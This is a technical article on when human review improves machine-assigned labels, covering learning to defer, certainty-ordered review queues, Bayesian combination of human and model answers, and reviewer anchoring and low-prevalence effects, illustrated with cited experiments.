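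Raghu and colleagues also let a machine's error count λ times as much as a person's. The value of a review is then λ(1 − m(x)) − (1 − h(x)), which can change the order. With λ = 3, the value is 3 × 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.90 for item A and 3 × 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.85 for item B, so A comes first again. Reviewing A is still expected to leave the same number of errors, but a person makes them instead of a machine, which might matter where someone has to answer for each decision.

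### Learning to defer

A team can also train the machine both to label items and to choose which ones to pass to a person, which is called *learning to defer*. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed this in *Predict Responsibly* as an improvement on having the machine decline to answer based on its certainty alone. The loss for an item is the machine's loss if the machine answers and the person's loss if it passes the item on. The paper gives the example of a model that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is wrong about them even more often, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

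They also prove that if the person's loss is the same on every item, learning to defer has the same objective as ordinary rejection with a suitable penalty. This matches the case above, where ordering by certainty is right because reviewer accuracy is constant.

In one experiment, Madras and colleagues predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They simulated the person with a second neural network that also knew whether a defendant had reoffended violently, which reveals the answer for those who had. They then reversed 30% of this network's answers on defendants younger than average. The simulated person was then less accurate overall than the first model, but the two together outperformed either alone. The deferring model passed on more of the older defendants, on whom the simulated person was reliable. Roughly the first 40% of the cases it passed on improved accuracy, whereas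 with ordinary rejection the first tenth helped little more than the last.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that accuracy is highest when the machine defers wherever h(x) is at least m(x), which means wherever the expected gain is not negative. To learn this, they treat "defer" as one more label. For an item with true label y, the training loss is

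Loss = −ln p_y − e × ln p_defer

where e is 1 if the expert was right on the item and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, the machine can lower the loss only by giving the true label a higher probability. When the expert was right, it can also do so by raising the probability of deferring.

This method gives a yes-or-no decision, but a team with a fixed budget needs an order. Their proof supplies one. At the lowest possible loss, p_defer is h/(1 + h), and the largest label probability, p_max, is m/(1 + h). Solving for the expected gain gives

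h − m = (p_defer − p_max) / (1 − p_defer)

A team could sort by this value, though a real model only approximates the lowest possible loss.

Raghu and colleagues trained the classifier first and estimated the expert's errors separately. Mozannar and Sontag object that this may waste a classifier's limited capacity or data on items the expert handles well. In one simulation with only 2,000 training images, the expert could recognize five of ten kinds of objects in small photographs. Training for both tasks together reached a joint accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the separate method. On a larger set of tweets with another simulated expert, the difference was only about half a percentage point (92.9% against 92.4%).

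This advantage disappears if the machine is a language model that the team can't retrain. The labels are then fixed, and sorting by expected gain gives the best choice as long as the probabilities are right. Choosing the items while also training the machine is much harder. In *Classification Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues (2020) prove that this is NP-hard for a common family of classifiers, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They use an approximation that adds one item at a time to the set that people handle.

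### What it takes to know where reviewers err

Estimating h(x) requires reviewers' answers on items whose true labels are known. Mozannar and Sontag tested how well deferral works when such answers are scarce, using CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 answers from online workers for each of 10,000 small photographs. They drew one answer at random per photograph to represent an average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. They trained on half of these photographs and tested on the other half. Another 50,000 training photographs had true labels but no human answers.

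| Method | Share sent to annotator | Machine accuracy on the rest | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict annotator errors on the 50,000, then train on everything | 48% | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Train on the 50,000, then learn to defer | 39% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| Separate estimates for machine and annotator | 21% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

The first method has the highest joint accuracy but uses more than twice as many human answers as the third. A team with a fixed budget can't tell from this comparison which method would give it the better queue. With separate estimates, joint accuracy was slightly lower than the annotator's alone, though the annotator had to label only a fifth of the photographs.

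These figures imply, by the identity for joint accuracy, that the annotator was right on about 91% to 93% of the photographs sent for review, compared with 95.2% of all photographs. Those photographs were therefore somewhat harder for people too, so using a reviewer's average accuracy would overstate what the reviews add.

The number of answers needed grows quickly when there are several reviewers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that the usual two-stage training queries every expert on every training item, which defeats the purpose of saving expert effort. With three experts and 10,000 items, that is 30,000 queries. The paper's own method uses a number of queries that grows roughly with the square root of the number of items, if one of the rules under consideration is perfect.

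A simpler approach is to estimate reviewers' average accuracy on each kind of item, such as sarcastic comments or comments in a second language, but even this takes a fair number of answers. If reviewers are right 80% of the time on one kind and 90% on another, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points with 50 answers on each, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. With 400 answers on each, the standard error is 2.5 points. A team without that much data might do better to sort by certainty, because a noisy estimate of h(x) pushes items to the top when reviewers merely got lucky on the test items.

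Recent work also addresses which part of an item people should check. *When Should Humans Step In?* splits the judgment of a conference paper into ten aspects and values a human assessment of an aspect by how much it should reduce the error in the final score. This reduction depends on how much the aspect matters for the score and how uncertain it remains after the language model's assessment. In a linear model with unrelated aspects, the reduction is the aspect's squared weight times its remaining variance. An aspect with weight 0.5 and variance 0.2 is worth 0.05, while one with weight 0.1 and variance 0.8 is worth only 0.008, although it is much more uncertain. The method treats human assessments as the truth, so it doesn't cover aspects on which reviewers are unreliable.

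### Combining the answers by Bayes' rule

In everything above, the reviewer's answer replaces the machine's. A team can instead combine them. Suppose the machine gives a comment a probability of 0.6 of being toxic, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time on toxic and harmless comments alike calls it "not toxic". The reviewer would give this answer for 20% of toxic comments and 80% of harmless ones, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the comment is toxic is

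(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27

The label changes to "not toxic". If the machine's initial probability had been 0.9, the updated probability would be 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and the label would stay "toxic".

Let q be the machine's certainty and r the reviewer's accuracy. The odds in favour of the machine's label start at q/(1 − q), and a reviewer who disagrees multiplies them by (1 − r)/r. The label changes if the result is below 1, which happens only when r is greater than q. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time can therefore never change a label with a certainty above 80%, so there is no point in asking for that review alone.

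With two labels, this is also the condition for a positive expected gain. A team that checks only items with a positive gain will get the same final labels whether it combines the answers or lets the reviewer override the machine. If people also check other items, combining prevents a single reviewer's answer from overturning the machine's labels on them. Combining can also use several opinions. At a starting probability of 0.9 for "toxic", one "not toxic" from the reviewer above leaves the label in place, but two independent ones lower the probability to 0.36 and change the label.

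With more than two labels, combining can beat both judges on the same item. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use the general form

P(true label is j | reviewer answers i) = φ_ij p_j / Σ_k φ_ik p_k

where p_j is the machine's calibrated probability for label j, and φ_ij is how often the reviewer answers i when the true label is j. Suppose the machine gives 0.85 to harmless, 0.13 to insulting and 0.02 to threatening, and the reviewer is right 80% of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two labels. An answer of "insulting" changes the label, because 0.13 × 0.8 is more than 0.85 × 0.1. An answer of "threatening" doesn't. The combined label is right 86.9% of the time, compared with 85% for the machine and 80% for the reviewer.

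Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs with one human answer for each.

| Photographs | Human error | Machine error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 labels | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Distorted photographs, 16 labels | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

As few as ten photographs with known labels were enough to set up a combination that was more accurate than either the human or the classifier alone. The method needs so few because it starts from the assumption that people are usually right and image classifiers are usually overconfident. Calibration matters more here than for ordering a queue. When Kerrigan and colleagues made a classifier overconfident without changing any of its predicted labels, the combined error rate moved towards the classifier's own, and when they made it underconfident, the rate moved towards the human one.

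The calculation assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that among items with the same true label, the reviewer's answer doesn't depend on the machine's probabilities. For example, the reviewer must be as accurate on toxic comments that the machine scores at 0.6 as on those it scores at 0.99. Kerrigan and colleagues found only fairly weak dependence in their two sets, but the same items could easily be hard for both the machine and the reviewer. If the reviewer above is right only 55% of the time on doubtful comments, a "not toxic" answer lowers the probability that the comment is toxic from 0.6 to 0.55 instead of 0.27, and the label stays "toxic". Using the reviewer's accuracy on that kind of item is therefore safer than using the overall average. The assumption can also fail when reviewers see the machine's label before answering, because it may sway them.

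Asking reviewers how sure they are can make a review worthwhile even when they are less accurate than the machine. Suppose the machine is right on 80% of a set of two-label items. A reviewer is sure on half of them and right on 95% of those, but right on only 55% of the rest. The reviewer's average is 75%, so letting every answer override the machine would lower accuracy by 5 points. Overriding the machine only when the reviewer is sure would raise accuracy to 87.5% (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80), provided the machine is equally accurate on both halves.

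Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found such a benefit with neuroscientists. Experts and three Llama 2 models, released in 2023, had to tell real study abstracts from versions with altered results. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert's answer, weighted by confidence, improved every combination of models. Without the confidence weights, adding an expert did not reliably help. On distorted photographs, adding a person helped about as much without the weights as with them. Yáñez and colleagues chose models that weren't the best at the abstract task, because a far better machine might leave the experts little to add.

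## How the machine's starting accuracy changes the gain

When a team replaces its model with a more accurate one, its reviewers and their hours usually stay the same. The reviewers have fewer errors to find, and they may be less accurate than the new model. Both changes reduce how much reviews improve accuracy, though a good review queue can make up for some of the loss.

### Four machines and one reviewer

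Suppose a reviewer is right on 90% of items of every kind and has time to check 10% of them. Suppose also that four machines are right on 60%, 80%, 90% and 97% of all items, and on 50%, 55%, 65% and 85%, respectively, of the tenth they are least certain about. By the identity for joint accuracy, checking a random tenth changes accuracy by 0.1 × (0.90 − Acc), where Acc is the machine's accuracy on all items. Checking the least certain tenth changes it by 0.1 × (0.90 − m_R), where m_R is the machine's accuracy on that tenth.

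| Machine accuracy | Accuracy on least certain tenth | Gain from random checks (points) | Gain from ordered checks (points) | Added by ordering (points) | Share of errors removed by ordered checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | +3.0 | +4.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 80% | 55% | +1.0 | +3.5 | 2.5 | 17.5% |
| 90% | 65% | 0 | +2.5 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 97% | 85% | −0.7 | +0.5 | 1.2 | 17% |

The last column shows the errors the reviewer corrects minus the new ones they make, as a share of the machine's errors.

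When the machine is 97% accurate, checking its labels at random makes them less accurate. Of 100 randomly chosen labels, 97 are right before the review and only 90 after. The same reviewer still improves the final labels by checking the least certain tenth of them, because the machine is right on only 85% of those.

Subtracting the gain from random checks from the gain from ordered checks leaves

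Value of ordering = α × (Acc − m_R)

The reviewer's accuracy doesn't change the gain from ordering, as long as it is the same on every item. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would add half a point more in every row, with or without ordering.

The gain in points and the share of errors removed can move in opposite directions. When the machine's starting accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the gain from ordered checks falls from 4.0 to 2.5 points, but the share of errors removed rises from 10% to 25%. With GPT-4o as critic in *ACT as Human*, reviews removed a larger share of the errors on everyday objects than on irony in tweets, but accuracy on irony rose by more than twice as many points, partly because the review budget for irony was almost three times as large.

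The gain in points is the more useful figure for deciding whether reviews are worth paying for. At the earlier prices of $0.50 per review and $4 per error, checking 100 of 1,000 items from the 90% machine costs $50 and removes 25 errors, which saves $100. Checking 100 of 1,000 items from the 97% machine also costs $50 but removes only 5 errors, which saves $20, so the team loses money even though accuracy rises.

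A smaller budget might suit the 97% machine better. Suppose it is right on 60% of its 20 least certain items and on about 91% of the next 80, which averages to the assumed 85%. Checking the first 20 adds 6 right labels for $10. Checking the other 80 costs $40 and loses one right label, because the machine is slightly more accurate than the reviewer on those items.

### Why ordering is worth most between the extremes

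Let e be the machine's overall error rate, and suppose errors are L times as common among the reviewed items as in the whole set. Then

Value of ordering = α × e × (L − 1)

In the four-machine example, L rises from 1.25 to 2.25, 3.5 and 5 as the machines improve, while e falls from 40% to 20%, 10% and 3%. Ordering adds little for the weakest machine, because its errors are so common, or for the strongest, because it has few errors to move up the queue.

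Where the gain peaks depends on the assumed numbers, but it peaks even with a perfect order. If errors outnumber reviews, every label people review is wrong, and ordering adds α × Acc, which grows with machine accuracy. If reviews outnumber errors, people reach every error, and ordering adds (1 − α) × (1 − Acc), which shrinks as accuracy grows. The two amounts are equal, and the gain is largest, when the error rate equals the budget. With a budget of 10%, a perfect order would add 6, 8, 9 and 2.7 points for the four machines.

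Under the earlier ceiling on review efficiency for two labels, ordering by a calibrated machine's certainty can add at most α × (Acc − 0.5). The largest possible gain then occurs when the error rate is half the budget. With a budget of 10%, that is at 95% accuracy, where ordering could add up to 4.5 points. For the 60% machine, it could add at most 1 point.

A better machine therefore makes ordering more valuable only if its errors become concentrated faster than they disappear. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), which studies showing annotators where an object detector is unsure of its boxes, predicts that the benefit should grow as the detector improves and its uncertainty estimates become sharper. This is an expectation rather than a measured result. It is plausible for a mediocre detector but can't hold all the way to perfect accuracy.

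In *ACT as Human*, models that labelled more accurately also tended to be better at spotting wrong labels, which is some indirect evidence that stronger models can produce better review queues. But the comparison had different models check the same labels, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model's own remaining errors are easier or harder to find.

The formula also needs a correction if reviewers do worse on doubtful items. If h is their accuracy on the whole set and h_R their accuracy on the reviewed items, then

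Value of ordering = α × [(Acc − m_R) − (h − h_R)]

Ordering then helps only if the machine's accuracy drops by more than the reviewers' does.

### People checking a more accurate fact-checker

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with reviewers who were less accurate than the machine. The items were 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. The machine was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to search the web and judge whether each sentence was accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times. Its label was the most common verdict among the validly formatted runs, and its certainty was the agreement among those runs. The reference answer was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

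The reviewers were 475 people recruited online without any test of their fact-checking ability. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The machine alone was right 87.7% of the time. When people labelled only the 280 sentences with a certainty of 0.62 or less and the machine labelled the rest, accuracy was 89.3%.

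| Sentences | Share of the set | Machine | People, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 least certain | 14.6% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Other 1,638 (calculated) | 85.4% | about 92% | about 82% |
| All 1,918 | 100% | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The identity confirms the result: 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) is 1.6 points, and 87.7% plus 1.6 points is 89.3%. If people had labelled 280 random sentences, accuracy would have fallen by about 1 point, so ordering was worth about 2.6 points. The machine's accuracy was 27 points lower on the doubtful sentences than on the whole set, while people's was only 9 points lower. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% instead of 80.6% for the overall majority vote. With that figure, random checks would have lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and ordering would have been worth 2.0.)

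A gain of 1.6 points amounts to about 30 sentences. The machine was wrong on about 111 of the 280, so perfect reviewers would have raised joint accuracy to about 93.5%.

The 30 extra right answers also took about 1,540 ratings, or 5.5 for each of 280 sentences. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 67.3% of the same sentences. At that accuracy, one rating per sentence would have added about 19 right answers, so the other 1,260 ratings added only about 11 more. A team with a fixed number of ratings should count all of them, and may get more right answers by spreading them over more sentences, provided a single rater is still more accurate than the machine on those.

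Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it was among those that gave the highest joint accuracy on these same sentences, so 89.3% is probably somewhat optimistic. Their significance test (p = 0.012) doesn't correct for that choice. But the exact cut-off doesn't seem to matter much. A range of cut-offs below 0.74 beat the machine alone, and when people rated the sentences again later, 0.62 gave 90.3% and the best cut-off gave 90.4%. The sentences and the machine's verdicts were the same both times, so a team with new material would still have to test its own cut-off.

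### Giving the reviewers help

Jain and colleagues also tried to make raters more accurate by showing them parts of the machine's work. They divided the raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the others saw different combinations of the machine's search results, the quotations it chose as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its certainty. In a "debate" condition, raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 least certain sentences, where the paper reports it.

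| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the machine was right | Where the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |
| Debate | 64.9% | – | – |

The five conditions not in the table did slightly better than no help, but the differences could easily be chance. Raters who saw the verdict along with the reasoning followed it whether it was right or wrong. Quotations helped when the verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One caption in the paper lists the accuracy without help as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, which would reduce the benefit of quotations from 6 points to 4. The 67.3% figure looks correct, because the separate figures for sentences the machine got right and sentences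 it got wrong average to about 67.4%.

Quotations were the only one of the nine kinds of help that did better than no help by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.023). This is weaker evidence than the same p-value from a single planned test. If none of the nine had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 19% of the time.

The team then collected more ratings with quotations, this time from anyone in the pool. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and joint accuracy reached 91.3%, which matches the identity's 91.2% within rounding. But some of these raters had practised in earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first round, so the 2-point difference combines the effects of the quotations and practice.

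A last round helps separate the two effects. By then, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280. Joint accuracy was 90.3% with no help and 90.5% with quotations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Showing everything, including the machine's certainty, lowered joint accuracy to 88.9%. Practice could therefore explain about half of the earlier 2 points, but this split is rough because the last round had fewer ratings per sentence (3.6).

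The gain from unassisted reviews grew from 1.6 to 2.6 points as the reviewers improved, even though the machine's labels stayed the same. Separately, offering raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay had no clear effect on their accuracy (68.9% against 67.3%). For a team with a strong machine, practice looks like a safer way to improve reviews than showing reviewers the machine's conclusions.

### Thirteen image classifiers

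Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, varied the machine and kept the same people. They trained thirteen classifiers to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cat and lorry, using online workers' labels, which contained many mistakes. The classifiers were right on 84.5% to 90.0% of 10,000 test photographs, and individual workers on about 82%.

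Liu and colleagues then replaced each classifier's low-certainty labels with one person's answers. Accuracy rose for all thirteen classifiers. The table lists five of them and the share of errors removed, which is calculated from the reported gains.

| Classifier | Alone | With one person's answers | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORES | 84.5% | 89.2% | +4.7 | 30% |
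| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 90.1% | +5.1 | 34% |
| GCE | 86.3% | 90.5% | +4.1 | 30% |
| NLS | 88.4% | 91.2% | +2.8 | 24% |
| Co-teaching | 90.0% | 92.7% | +2.7 | 27% |

People added less accuracy to the stronger classifiers, as they do with ordered checks in the four-machine example. But here the share of errors they removed didn't rise with machine accuracy. It was between 24% and 34% for all thirteen classifiers and, if anything, lower for the stronger ones.

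However, the study didn't fix the review budget. A stronger classifier probably gives fewer labels below a given certainty, so some of the decline in the gain may come from people reviewing fewer photographs. The study doesn't report how many they labelled. Liu and colleagues also chose the cut-off using the test photographs, as Jain and colleagues did with their test sentences.

People could improve on the results of machines that were more accurate than they were overall, because people's accuracy barely depended on the machine's certainty. Liu and colleagues fitted lines to groups of photographs and found that people's accuracy fell by about 1 point for every 10 points that the classifier's fell. The lines cross at about 79%, so people were more accurate than the classifier where it was right less often than that. Raghu and colleagues' doctors were also less accurate than their machine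 overall, but improved its results on some eye photographs.

Every classifier was more accurate than the people, but using a second classifier's answers instead of a person's added only 1.1 to 2.4 points, even with the best available partner. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes. A reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much they can improve a particular machine's results.

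The thirteen classifiers span only 5.5 points of accuracy, and all were trained on flawed labels. Classifiers trained on correct labels do far better on these photographs. The results don't show whether the same people would still help a machine that is right 97% of the time.

### Language models reviewing stronger ones

A more recent experiment used language models instead of human reviewers. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, formed 48 pairs from twelve open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on questions in mathematics, general knowledge, coding and reasoning. In each pair, one model answered the questions and the other reviewed each answer, either keeping or correcting it. The two models in a pair differed in accuracy by 0.5 to 39.6 points. The reviewer saw every answer, so there was no queue.

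When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average. It clearly fell in 22 of the 48 pairs and clearly rose in 8. In 7 of those 8, the two models' starting accuracy differed by at most 7 points. Among the 13 pairs that differed by 14 points or more, accuracy clearly fell in 10. In the worst case reported, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's coding accuracy by 12 points.

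Each extra 10 points in the accuracy gap between the two models was associated with a further loss of only about 1.5 points. If the weaker model's own answers had replaced the stronger model's, accuracy would have fallen by the full 10 points. The loss was smaller because reviewers who could see an answer usually kept it. This also limited how many errors they corrected. On questions that only the weaker model had answered correctly by itself, the final answer was right just 17% of the time.

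The four-machine example assumes that the reviewer's answers don't depend on the machine's label. If the reviewer sees the label and tends to keep it, random checks of the 97% machine would do less harm than the table suggests, but ordered checks would also help less.

Stronger reviewers greatly improved weaker models' accuracy, but mostly by supplying answers the reviewers could have given alone. Review by the same Qwen model raised a Llama model's accuracy in mathematics by 33.2 points, and the result was still 6.4 points below Qwen's own accuracy. A team with such a model should have it label everything, but human reviewers rarely have time to do that.

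Zhang and Shrestha found that having both models answer separately and then choosing between the answers was, on average, 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker model review the stronger, and about 1 point more accurate than the stronger model alone. An ideal choice would have added 7.5 points. The hybrid confirmation tree also relies on separate answers, and it too stops helping once the machine's accuracy is far enough above the people's.

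These models are much weaker than the best current ones, and all ran without extended reasoning in the main tests. Zhang and Shrestha also didn't test showing a weaker reviewer only the answers the stronger model is least certain about. That arrangement worked for Jain and colleagues and for Liu and colleagues, so the losses here are not evidence against using a queue.

### Finding out how accurate the machine is

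A team that treats its reviewers' answers as the truth can't tell which row of the four-machine table applies to it. Suppose there are two possible labels, the machine is right 97% of the time, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The machine and the reviewer then agree on 0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10, or 87.6% of items. A team that counts every disagreement as a machine error would put the machine's accuracy at 87.6% and conclude that 100 random reviews correct about 12 errors, when those reviews would actually leave 7 fewer correct labels than before.

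The team therefore needs a sample with more reliable labels, such as the verdicts from several trained people that Jain and colleagues used. The sample should cover different levels of certainty, because the decision depends on the machine's accuracy on the items people would check as well as its overall accuracy. Choi and colleagues found that grouping items by the models' stated confidence and sampling from each group estimated overall accuracy with little bias, even though the models were overconfident.

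The closer the machine's accuracy on doubtful items is to the reviewers', the more labelled items a team needs to tell which is more accurate. Suppose the machine is right on 85% of its least certain tenth and the reviewer on 90%, with independent errors. With 100 reliably labelled items from that tenth, the measured difference has a standard error of about 4.7 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. With 400 items, the standard error falls to about 2.3 points. But 400 is four times the number of items the reviewer checks in a batch of 1,000, so the test makes sense only if the team plans to use the same machine on many similar batches.

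## How people review a queue of doubtful cases

Reviewers who label nearly all items correctly can do far worse on the few that a machine defers to them. Individual volunteers had matched the consensus label on the Serengeti wildlife pictures about 96% of the time. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) then tested 198 people recruited online on 80 pictures that its machine had deferred. They correctly judged whether a picture contained an animal 58.4% of the time. Part of the drop may be because they were not the same people as the volunteers, but many of the deferred pictures were also hard, with distant or half-hidden animals.

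At that accuracy, reviews achieve very little. When the machine's label was hidden, people were right on 66.3% of the pictures the machine labelled correctly and 50.5% of those it labelled incorrectly. Since the machine was right on 57.7% of all 1,297 deferred pictures, people would be right on roughly 0.577 × 66.3% + 0.423 × 50.5%, or 59.6%. The machine made about 549 errors on these pictures, but reviewing them all would produce a net gain of only about 25 correct labels.

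Average accuracy can mislead because the items in the queue are harder, but also because reviewers may see the machine's label, may know why they received an item, and encounter many more errors in the queue than in the whole set.

### Seeing the machine's label

People who see a suggested answer before giving their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called *anchoring*. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 online workers who tagged quotes from community conversations. Most of the experiment used 200 quotes from New York about health and vaccination, with 20 possible tags such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people tagged each quote. One group saw only the quote, while other groups also saw GPT-4's tags as plain text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

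Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented, and the note about AI did not prevent the increase. GPT-4's average F1 against the majority's tags rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4's tags had not changed. A team will therefore overstate its machine's accuracy if it measures the machine against labels people gave while looking at its output. Suggestions can also change a study's findings. The tag for basing vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them.

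These tags are subjective, so the experiment shows how far people follow suggestions, not how many mistakes they make. Workers took longer with GPT-4's tags (66 to 79 seconds per quote) than without them (54 seconds), though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the tags were.

A simple model shows what anchoring does to a review. Suppose a reviewer adopts the displayed label on a share s of items, regardless of whether it is right, and gives an independent answer on the rest. The reviewer's accuracy is then s × m + (1 − s) × h, so

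Gain with anchoring = (1 − s) × (h − m)

If the machine is right on 55% of the queue and a reviewer working alone is right on 90%, the reviewer's own judgments would raise accuracy by 35 percentage points. A reviewer who adopts the machine's label half the time would raise it by only 17.5.

The wildlife experiment roughly fits this model. Seeing the machine's label raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points where the label was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. The drop could be larger even if wrong labels were no more persuasive, because people already agreed with most of the right labels, leaving fewer answers to change. Both changes would be about the size observed if people had switched to the machine's label in about a sixth of their disagreements with it, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the label also raised agreement with it more when people were unsure, by 11.6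 points on low-confidence answers compared with 4.5 points on high-confidence ones. Anchoring may therefore be worse in a queue of doubtful items than in the whole set.

Experience may protect against anchoring. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed brain scans, some of which had false alarms from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false alarms unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, so these figures are rough.

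People can also give a machine's predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found this in an online fact-checking experiment and attributed it mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. People also made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. This drop in effort should matter less in a queue sorted by certainty, where most predictions are uncertain, than in one sorted by disagreement, where a confident prediction may be wrong.

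### Being told that the machine deferred

The wildlife experiment also tested whether it helps to tell people that the machine was unsure. Each person saw 20 pictures in each of four conditions. The team chose the pictures so that the machine was right on exactly half of them.

| What people saw with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the machine | 58.4% |
| That the machine deferred | 61.9% |
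| The machine's label | about 56.5% (calculated) |
| Both | about 59% (calculated) |

People's accuracy rose by 3.5 points when they were told only that the machine had deferred, but also showing them the machine's label removed most of that gain. The paper suggests that people took the message to mean the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but the team did not measure how long they looked.

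The benefit could be smaller in practice. Participants saw the message on only half of their pictures, so those pictures stood out. In a real queue, the machine has deferred every item, so the message would appear on all of them and reviewers may stop noticing it. According to the paper, the exact results are unlikely to carry over to other tasks. Still, two experts in this kind of picture also did better with the message, and it is easy to include.

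### How common errors are in the queue

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when *prevalence*, the share of items that contain one, is low. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) reports that mammogram readers missed cancers when prevalence was 1% that readers found when it was 50%.

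People could miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people demand much more evidence, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. The shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and reviewers of a real queue seldom get that feedback.

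Errors are more common in a good review queue than in the outputs as a whole, perhaps nearly half of the cases rather than a few percent. This should lead reviewers to catch a larger share of the errors but also to change more labels that were right. The closest test of this is *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). Three radiologists read 758 mammograms without knowing that half came from women with cancer. They read them first without an AI's output, then with it at least six weeks later. The table compares their decisions with those that other radiologists had made on the same mammograms in routine screening, where cancer is rare.

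| Reading | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women not recalled | Right decisions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 61% | 98% | 79.8% |
| List with 50% cancers | 81% | 67% | 74.1% |
| Same list, with AI output | 75% | 86% | 80.5% |

Without AI, the radiologists found 75 more cancers than routine screening had and recalled 118 more healthy women. Overall accuracy fell, but their decisions were still better than routine screening's if missing a cancer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a needless recall. The AI's cut-off came from routine screening, and its output moved the radiologists back towards routine decisions. Individual radiologists changed their decisions from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive 6 times. The woman was healthy in 111 of the 168 cases.

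Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold for a recall, but that can't be the whole explanation. A change in threshold alone would not have affected *d′*, a measure of how well readers separate cases with cancer from those without. The counts imply that *d′* fell from about 2.4 in routine screening to 1.3 in the study. The study's radiologists had no earlier images or patient histories, which probably made the reading harder. Researchers also assembled the list by hand, so it only approximates a queue sorted by a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) warns that a list with many cancers may make readers more vigilant, so the share of mistakes they correct there is not an estimate for routine screening.

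Prevalence also changes within a queue. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the first hundred contain 45 errors and the sixth hundred contain 9. If the laboratory rates applied, reviewers would miss about 7% of the errors in the first hundred and 16% in the sixth, so the benefit of further reviews would fall faster than the number of errors. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) found that prevalence in one batch of skin lesions affects decisions in the next. A reviewer who goes straight from the top of the queue to a random check may therefore judge the random items differently from someone who starts with them.

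### Colouring the doubtful parts

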